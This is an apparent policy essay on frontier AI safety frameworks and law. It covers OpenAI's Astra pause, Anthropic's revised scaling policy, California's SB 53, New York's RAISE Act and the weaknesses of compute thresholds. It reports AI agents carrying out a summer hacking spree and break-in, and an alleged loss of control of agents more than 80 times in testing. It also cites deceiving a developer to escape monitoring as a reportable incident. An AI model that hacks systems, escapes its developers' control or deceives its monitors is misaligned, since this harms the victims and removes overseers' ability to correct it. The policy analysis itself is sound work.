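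OpenAI began to rewrite the framework while it was still applying it to Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported the decision on 18 August. The two conditions OpenAI used to designate Astra in September were essentially those it had published in April 2025, so the threshold did not move in the way that critics of movable thresholds worry about. The company also said it wanted the new version to cover more of the training process, which would make the framework stricter if OpenAI follows through.

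### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Less than six months before the Astra announcement, Anthropic gave up the kind of promise that OpenAI was about to test. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was the first safety framework of its kind, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. According to the original commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic later described this as a public promise not to train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

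Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company kept its existing protections, including ASL-3, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, previously a commitment for future models, became a recommendation.

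Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in two situations, both involving a model that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but the duty ends if it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it must match their precautions before continuing. Neither situation is likely to arise often, because the leading companies have been only months apart and a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from the second duty. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but it did not commit to doing so.

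Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted by Futurism. A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

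Another reason was the pressure within Anthropic, which Karnofsky had described, to declare its models below the thresholds. A promise to pause could therefore have made Anthropic's public statements about its models less honest.

Williams and Freund argue against the change because they think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning that governments might have acted on, because a company rarely gives up revenue over a danger it does not believe in. Governments can much more easily ignore a published report that the risk is too high if the company releases the model anyway. Williams and Freund add that other companies may weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic's example, and that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for laws that bind its competitors too.

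Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the revision more favourably. They doubted Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy had always been conditional. In 2023 an escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By their account, the 2026 version made the exception the default, so Anthropic now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

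In return, the public gets more information. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover some models Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it thinks the models' benefits justify their risks. If Anthropic relies on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only when the report on a very capable model omits information an expert would need.

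The defence argues persuasively against keeping the old promise, because a pledge that a company will not keep misleads everyone who relies on it. But it does not show that Anthropic had to give up so much. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals, or to board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Anthropic abandoned the promise because of a forecast that it would pause while careless rivals went ahead, a situation it conceded "has not yet arisen".

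### When a voluntary trigger binds

The length of the pause probably explains much of the difference between the two companies. At METR's recent doubling time of 129 days, a competitor's time horizon would grow by about 8 per cent during OpenAI's two-week pause. If a company had to pause for a year to build defences against state-backed thieves, its competitors' time horizons would grow about sevenfold. OpenAI could tolerate a two-week delay, but Anthropic feared that its old policy would one day require one closer to a year, since Karnofsky considers the strongest level of security currently impossible.

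This evidence supports a limited version of the claim that companies follow their conditional rules once their models reach the trigger capabilities. Companies have kept promises that they could satisfy within weeks, using safeguards they knew how to build. No company has yet shown that it would keep a promise that required a long pause while its competitors continued. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found in its most recent AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

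OpenAI also has an escape clause. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company's announcement that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, admit the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It did not invoke the clause in any of its posts about Astra, so the case does not show how it would apply the clause if a competitor released such a system.

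A company can also show restraint without a trigger. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic still withheld Mythos from the public six weeks later because of its hacking ability. The Astra case is some evidence that thresholds matter, though a sceptic could conclude from Mythos that companies slow down when they are alarmed, whatever they have written. With Astra, OpenAI had to decide whether its model met a public definition, and once it admitted that the model might, it had a stated reason to stop parts of the work before anyone had misused it. A company may hold back without such a definition, but if it doesn't, outsiders can't point to a commitment it has broken.

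People who expected slow progress had little reason to object to OpenAI's Critical threshold. From its publication in April 2025 until August 2026, it led OpenAI to pay for tests but not to stop any work. OpenAI imposed restrictions when a model appeared to have the capability, as supporters of if-then rules had predicted.

Competition remains the main weakness. A day after OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping, though all the frontier developers had signed a letter about "pacing" their work. By October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was calling for governments to change companies' incentives and help them coordinate. This is close to Anthropic's position in February, and both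 companies are in effect admitting that their own triggers are not enough.

### The legal force of a company's own framework

California's SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about their compliance. The state attorney general can seek penalties. But each developer decides how much its framework promises and can change it without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

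*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a disagreement over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the model's High rating in cybersecurity obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against it acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released it without them. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it, and accused OpenAI of failing to do even that.

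OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. The framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy when describing the risk, but its list of required safeguards has no such condition. However, the list requires these particular safeguards for large-scale internal use and does not mention release. When a law requires a company to follow its own rules, ambiguity in those rules makes the legal requirement unclear too, and in this case OpenAI was the first to interpret the ambiguous wording it had written. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

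Both companies have since put their legal duties and their wider promises in separate documents. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 and similar laws, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, ten weeks before the Astra announcement, to cover SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Its Preparedness Framework still governs the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

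A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may therefore have no legal force. No court has ruled on this, and a company that lied about keeping such a promise might still be liable for misleading the public. But to punish OpenAI for continuing work on a Critical model, a prosecutor would probably have to show that the legal document also required it to stop. Keeping the two documents separate is reasonable, because a company that faces fines for missing an ambitious goal will set easier ones, but the strongest if-then commitments may then be the ones the state can't enforce.

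A company's leaders control changes to either kind of document. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic published three more versions in about three months after version 3.0. At OpenAI, executives including the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose changes to the legal framework, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, and the company reviews it at least once a year.

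Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but those that do can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duty to assess and reduce serious risks. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and commits to going ahead with a model only if it meets them. The signatory must also tell the EU's AI Office how and why it has changed its framework. The code is closer to an enforceable if-then rule than anything in SB 53, because a company that weakened its criteria would have to justify the change to a regulator that can investigate it. The company still makes the first judgement about whether a risk is acceptable.

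In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that the Hugging Face break-in had fallen outside the law's reporting rules. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That is a reason to examine the details of OpenAI's proposal, particularly any fixed costs that a smaller developer could not afford, but a poor reason to leave the thresholds voluntary. A binding rule would also constrain OpenAI, which could no longer rewrite its framework during the next such case.

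## When compute thresholds bind

Legislators have rarely written capability thresholds into law. They have mostly used compute thresholds, based on the number of operations used to train a model, to decide which models and companies a law covers. Supporters of if-then rules can generally reassure sceptics that the rules will bind only if dangerous capabilities arrive. For a compute threshold, this holds only while compute and capability rise together, because the duty begins when a company uses that much compute, whatever the resulting model can do.

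### Why laws count operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, so a regulator can use it to decide early which models to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider this one of its main advantages. Most other criteria can only be applied later, since a model's capabilities can't be tested until it exists and its users can't be counted until its release.

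Calculating training compute is mostly multiplication. An A100, a chip made by Nvidia, can perform 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10,000 of these chips a year, even if they ran at full speed. A company would struggle to hide a project of that size, and a cloud provider that rented out the chips could confirm the total without learning how the model works.

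Compute also correlates with capability. Scaling laws relate training compute to a model's errors in predicting text, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable in other ways. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts most small companies. Heim and Koessler still call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some very large models may be harmless and some small ones dangerous.

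### Which models and companies the rules cover

Most of the current rules and bills combine a test of the model's training compute with a test of the developer's finances.

| Rule | Test for the model | Test for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | For most duties, revenue above $500 million in the previous year | In force since January 2026 |
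| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | For most duties, revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Two higher tiers, set by revenue and AI spending | In committee in September 2026 |
| Senate draft | "Most advanced capabilities" | None reported | No published text; talks stalled in September 2026 |

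The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the rule as in force in September 2026. According to an explanatory recital, the training total should include the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by other models.

The higher American figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, and SB 53 kept it. Under SB 53's text, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification counts toward the threshold. A model above the threshold is legally a "frontier model" even if dozens of newer models have overtaken it. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that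 some duties apply to every developer of such a model, but most apply only to large developers, whose revenue is combined with that of their affiliates.

The RAISE Act that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered a model if it had both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The threshold for a distilled model was $5 million for its own compute, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Amendments of 27 March removed both the cost test and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses almost the same definitions as California's law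 and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds two tiers of developer. Over the previous three years, a "large" developer must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer must have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new duties of the kind in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

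Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes its scope only as models with the most advanced capabilities, so the bill may not use a compute threshold. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that by 29 September it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

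The financial tests can give different results for the same company. Suppose a start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earned $60 million in three years and spent $2 billion on AI. It is a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws, so most of the state laws' duties do not apply to it.

### Spending without new capability

Suppose that models stop improving in 2027, but companies keep training larger ones in the hope of restarting progress. Every year more models pass 10²⁶ operations, and each is a false trigger, because the law imposes duties on its developer although the model is no more dangerous than the last. A sceptic who accepted the law because it was supposed to add no new duties if progress stopped could fairly complain.

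Investors probably wouldn't pay indefinitely for models that don't improve, so a long stall should eventually reduce spending. But a company can cross a fixed threshold with the same number of chips and the same training time, because chips get faster. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use an estimate that chip efficiency rises by a factor of 1.65 a year. At that rate, faster chips alone would take a company whose largest model used 2 × 10²⁵ operations past 10²⁶ in a little over three years.

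The policy writer Dean Ball made a similar objection in a 2024 Hyperdimensional post, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He pointed out that one rack of Nvidia's newest servers had as much computing power as a building-sized government supercomputer unveiled two years earlier. On this argument, a threshold that covers only the frontier today will cover much of the industry within a few years. New York's original cost test would have limited this effect, because the law would have stopped covering a model that used 10²⁶ operations once that compute cost less than $100 million. The amended law instead protects small companies through the revenue test, but it still covers large companies however cheap their models become.

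GPT-4.5 is a partial example of high compute without matching capability. It scored below the older reasoning model o1 despite its very large pretraining run. If o1 used much less compute, as seems likely, a threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o1.

### How many models will pass

Kumar and Manning forecast how many publicly released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028 and compared those forecasts with approximate counts from April 2025.

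| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

In April 2025, the American threshold had hardly begun to bind. In the median forecast, the number of models above it grows fortyfold in less than four years, while the number above the European threshold grows about five and a half times.

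The forecast starts with the total compute the world will use for AI. Historical data suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, and a separate analysis of chip production and investment suggested 3.4 times. Kumar and Manning gave the second figure three times as much weight, which gave growth of about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that developers would devote 40 per cent of this compute to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. The rest would go to running models and to research experiments.

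The next step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In data from 2017 to 2023, about 90 per cent of each year's training compute typically went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9 per cent went to models ten to 100 times smaller than the largest. The forecasters assume that this pattern continues and that the largest model uses between 5 and 50 per cent of the year's total, a range they adjust for growing competition.

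If compute is divided among models in the same proportions each year, growth in total compute raises the number of models above a fixed threshold but not the number near the frontier. For example, suppose developers use 10²⁸ FLOP on released models in one year, and the largest model uses a fifth of it, or 2 × 10²⁷. Models within a factor of ten of that size account for 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If they average 6 × 10²⁶ each, there are 15 of them. The next year, developers use ten times as much compute. There are again 15 models within a factor of ten of the largest, plus another 15 in the tenfold size range below, and all 30 exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

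This calculation does not measure what the models can do. It depends on capability only indirectly, because the investment analysis assumed that capable models would earn the revenue to pay for more data centres. If companies found the money elsewhere, 81 models could pass 10²⁶ whether progress was fast or slow.

The number of models that a particular law covers may differ from the forecast. The forecast includes, for example, models released only in China and some image and video generators that the EU may not treat as general-purpose AI. It leaves out companies that may take on duties by modifying someone else's model. Its source, Epoch AI's database of notable models, also omits many obscure ones, so the medians are probably too low, although this matters less for models near the frontier. In California and New York, the revenue test should keep the number of companies with heavy duties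 well below the number of models, since one large developer may release several models a year.

### Capability without the compute

The opposite mismatch, a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, is more serious for safety. Compute is a poor guide when developers get more capability from each operation or use operations the law does not count.

Reasoning training is the best documented example. In a 2025 article written with policy writers at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of extra pretraining would have barely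 changed the scores. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering.

The American laws count reasoning training, but they weight every operation equally. Suppose one developer pretrains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and stops. Another pretrains with 9 × 10²⁵ and adds a tenth as much reasoning training, for a total of 9.9 × 10²⁵. Only the first model crosses the threshold, though the second may well be more capable.

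This gap could shrink. Epoch AI found that the compute used for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total for frontier models. A developer that uses that much compute for reasoning training will cross the 10²⁶ threshold anyway. The same trend has weakened the case for Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to count only pretraining compute. At the time, later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and at most 14 per cent in the ordinary cases they knew of.

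Distillation is harder to deal with, because most rules count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. If that ratio held today, a developer could distil a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations into a student trained with 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. The ratio may not hold for much larger models, but a student clearly needs less training compute than its teacher to reach similar capabilities, and companies routinely distil large models into ones that are cheaper to run. New York's amendment therefore removed a clause meant to close a real gap. The amended definition includes later modifications of an existing model, but a student is a new model, so its teacher's compute probably doesn't count.

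The total can also leave out compute used for other preparatory work. The EU counts the generation of synthetic data, but the state definitions do not mention it. Developers train reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, existing rules leave out the compute for these models, even though the quality of the grading strongly affects what the final model can do.

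A model can also gain capability after training ends. A developer can connect it to a web browser or a programming environment, or let it spend more computing time on each problem. Ansari argues that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts and reasons at greater length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and a hundredfold saving may be unusual. But the compute thresholds that Ansari examined, including the EU's, attach no duty to computing at the time of use, so a developer could replace any amount of training with it and the added computing would not trigger a duty.

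GPT-5 is a mild instance of this mismatch. It was more capable than GPT-4.5 but took less compute to train, reversing the usual relationship between generations. Nobody has shown that it had a dangerous capability that a compute threshold would have missed. Still, the reversal is a reason to doubt whether frontier rules that rely on compute thresholds would catch the next dangerous model, even though the disappointing product seemed to favor people who thought such rules unnecessary.

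### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that the thresholds only need to identify which models warrant a closer look. Transformer's 2024 *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes that developers test every model above a threshold for dangerous capabilities, and that the government restrict a model only if the tests find any. Heim and Koessler likewise argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

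Such a filter can tolerate many false triggers as long as the tests are fairly cheap. It also saves a great deal of work, because a law that required tests of every new model would make start-ups pay for thousands of evaluations, mostly of models nobody expects to be dangerous. Transformer argues that only the largest companies could afford this, and that critics who want to measure danger directly instead of using compute overlook this problem.

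But the same article shows how a filter can go wrong. It suggested setting a threshold above GPT-4's compute and "below GPT-5's anticipated compute". GPT-5 then came out without the large increase in compute that people had anticipated, so such a threshold might have missed the model it was meant to catch. The article recognised that o1 posed this problem, and proposed counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and perhaps the compute used to run the model. Versions of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold, in a clause the article called "a bit of a fudge".

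Ball's main criticism is that a compute threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute, which they already try to do because it costs money. He contrasts this with Dodd-Frank, the American banking law that treats banks differently according to their capital. Companies generally want to grow, so few would stay small just to avoid regulation. One of his examples of falling compute needs was an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

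Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who cuts compute to avoid a threshold will usually get a weaker model, and that better algorithms only gradually lower the compute needed for a given capability. This is persuasive for a company trying to build the best model, which will probably use the compute it saves on a larger training run. It is less persuasive for a company that wants to match last year's best model. If that model was dangerous, the company's own model may be too, and the company can train it without crossing the threshold.

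Ball thought governments had two bad options. They could raise the threshold as the frontier advanced and regulate only a few large companies that already took safety seriously. Or they could leave it at about 10²⁶ and eventually regulate much of the industry. California and New York left it there, but their revenue tests avoid most of the second problem. Ball's objection to the first option is weaker since the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI is one of those large companies.

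The disagreement is also narrower than the title of Ball's post suggests. He accepted that reporting requirements could still use a compute threshold, and mainly opposed using one to decide when to regulate models. Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most compute, and it does not recommend abandoning the measure. But it warns that compute may become too unreliable even to identify which models deserve scrutiny. Updating the threshold may not solve this, because the relationship between compute and capability now varies by training method.

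### Relative thresholds and tests of company size

One fix is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a law covering every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of that run's would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. That median is stable enough for a regulator to plan its staffing around.

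A relative threshold would weaken the reassurance to sceptics. Some model is always the largest, so the rule would cover about 15 models a year even if none were dangerous and progress had stopped long ago. It could also exempt a dangerous model just because another company trained a larger one. If one company trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and a more efficient competitor's model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would no longer be covered, even if it was better. Developers would also have trouble planning, because they could not know whether the law would cover a model without knowing the size of their competitors' training runs.

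Revenue tests spare a university or young company that crosses the compute threshold with cheap chips, so most false triggers fall on companies that can afford to comply. The tests don't correct those errors, and they create gaps. A well-funded start-up with no revenue might build a dangerous model and still avoid the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap by setting a much lower revenue figure and adding a test of AI spending, but a company that spent $10 billion and earned nothing would still not count as large.

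Legislators could go further and regulate the company instead of the model. Epoch AI suggests this to avoid arguments about which compute to count. Under this rule, a developer that spent more than a set amount on AI each year would have to manage the risks of everything it built, including distilled models and models it used only internally. The company could not escape the rule by splitting its work among several training runs, and a new training method would not make it obsolete. Ball's point about incentives also supports this approach, since a company that wants to lead the field can't easily keep its total spending small.

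The current laws do this only in part. A company becomes a large frontier developer based on its revenue and on having trained at least one model above 10²⁶ operations. But the safety framework that New York's law requires applies to the company's frontier models, and the company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A distilled model below the threshold can therefore fall outside both requirements even when the law already covers its developer. The FRONTIER Act has a similar starting point. A company that spent $12 billion on dozens of models, each trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, would not be a frontier developer.

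A full company-based rule would reduce missed triggers, but spending would still trigger it. The largest companies would have duties from the first day, even if AI progress were slow. Supporters therefore couldn't promise that the rule would have no effect in that case, and would have to argue that the duties cost little to meet or were useful in themselves. The rule would also miss a small company that discovered an unusually efficient way to train models.

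### Tests after the filter

Supporters of the law reassure sceptics that its expensive duties will apply only if dangerous capabilities arrive. Adding capability tests as a second step would do the most to make this true. Compute or company size would then trigger only notification and testing, and a developer would need the expensive safeguards only if the tests found a dangerous capability. If spending grew while capability stalled, companies would pay for the tests but not the safeguards.

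The saving could be large. Suppose that testing a model costs $2 million and that unnecessary safeguards cost $1 billion, the figure used earlier to illustrate a false trigger. If all 81 models in the median forecast for 10²⁶ were harmless, testing them would cost $162 million, while requiring safeguards for all of them would cost $81 billion. These prices are invented, but the comparison holds whenever tests cost far less than safeguards. Testing saves less when it cannot rule out a capability, as happened with Anthropic's models and biological weapons, because the developer may then need the safeguards anyway.

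A second step cannot catch a model that the first step filters out, but the tests are cheap enough to allow a wider first step. At the same price per model, testing all 165 models forecast to exceed 10²⁵ would cost $330 million. A legislature could also use company size as the first step, so that a large developer had to test its distilled models as well as its largest ones. That combination would cover most of the ways capability can grow without more compute, but only at large developers. To reach a small company, a regulator would need the power to designate a model based on its capabilities, as the European Commission can, and someone would first have to notice that the model was dangerous.

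The Senate negotiators' draft may try to set its scope by capability from the start. That scope would fit the danger more closely, but officials would still need a way to decide which models to test, which compute thresholds now provide.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely leave the second step to developers, who set their own capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would give part of that step to the government by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and at a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify it. A sceptic who thinks no model will be dangerous should expect the Secretary to issue no such orders.

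However, the power would cover only models above 10²⁶ operations. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let an official raise that threshold but not lower it, even though the official must take more efficient algorithms into account. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with half the compute, the official could not extend the emergency power to those that fell below the threshold.

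## What transparency rules require and cost

Capability tests can exempt harmless models from expensive safeguards, but transparency rules usually include no such test. A large developer must publish documents and report incidents even if none of its models is dangerous, so it would keep paying to comply if AI progress turned out to be slow. The argument that these rules cost little therefore depends on what the laws require.

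### What the laws require

The later state laws are modeled on SB 53. Its enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer must cover in its safety framework. They include how the developer sets capability thresholds, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risk from models it uses internally.

The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the report. A frontier developer with less revenue must publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

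The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

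Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury
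- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. Large developers must let these employees report concerns anonymously through an internal channel and must give them monthly updates on what the company has done about a report.

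New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adds a form of registration. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts, and pay its share of the supervising office's costs.

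The EU's code of practice relies more on reporting to a regulator than on publication. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and publish summaries only when publication helps reduce risk.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Goes to the AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Goes to the AI Office by release, with short delays allowed |
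| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection and an anonymous channel | No section on them | A promise not to retaliate |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
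| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties behind it are in force |

None of these rules requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. New York's registration requirement is the closest to such a rule in form, but the law does not let the office reject a complete statement because a model seems unsafe. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The EU's code is the closest in substance, but signatories judge for themselves whether a model meets their risk criteria.

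SB 53 doesn't require any particular test or safeguard. A California Assembly analysis notes that the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required outside audits and shutdown mechanisms, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

### The first year of SB 53

Much of what developers have filed under SB 53 is confidential. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out, and so are developers' summaries of risk from internal use of their models. The state will not begin publishing annual, anonymised reports on incidents until January 2027, so the public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported.

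The published documents have already caused disputes. In September, the Midas Project, which had already complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, alleged that OpenAI had promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not published them with its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders could allege this only because they could compare OpenAI's promises with what it published. But the state has no routine way to check what a company does in private. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

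SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, partly because nobody reported deaths or a billion dollars in damage from it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the break-in anyway and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. On 16 November he announced a lawsuit accusing the company of inadequate safeguards and of obstructing his inquiries (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. A court may still have to consider SB 53, because the unfair-competition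 law also covers conduct that other statutes forbid.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are allegations, but they suggest that SB 53's duty to report incidents is cheap partly because it covers so little. Requiring a report on each loss of control would have given the state much more information, at a much higher cost to OpenAI.

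### What is known about the cost

The best official figures are for the state's costs, not the developers'. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. The department apparently made this estimate before legislators changed the bill to send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The analysis also includes $2.5 million for planning a public computing cluster, which is a separate part of the law.

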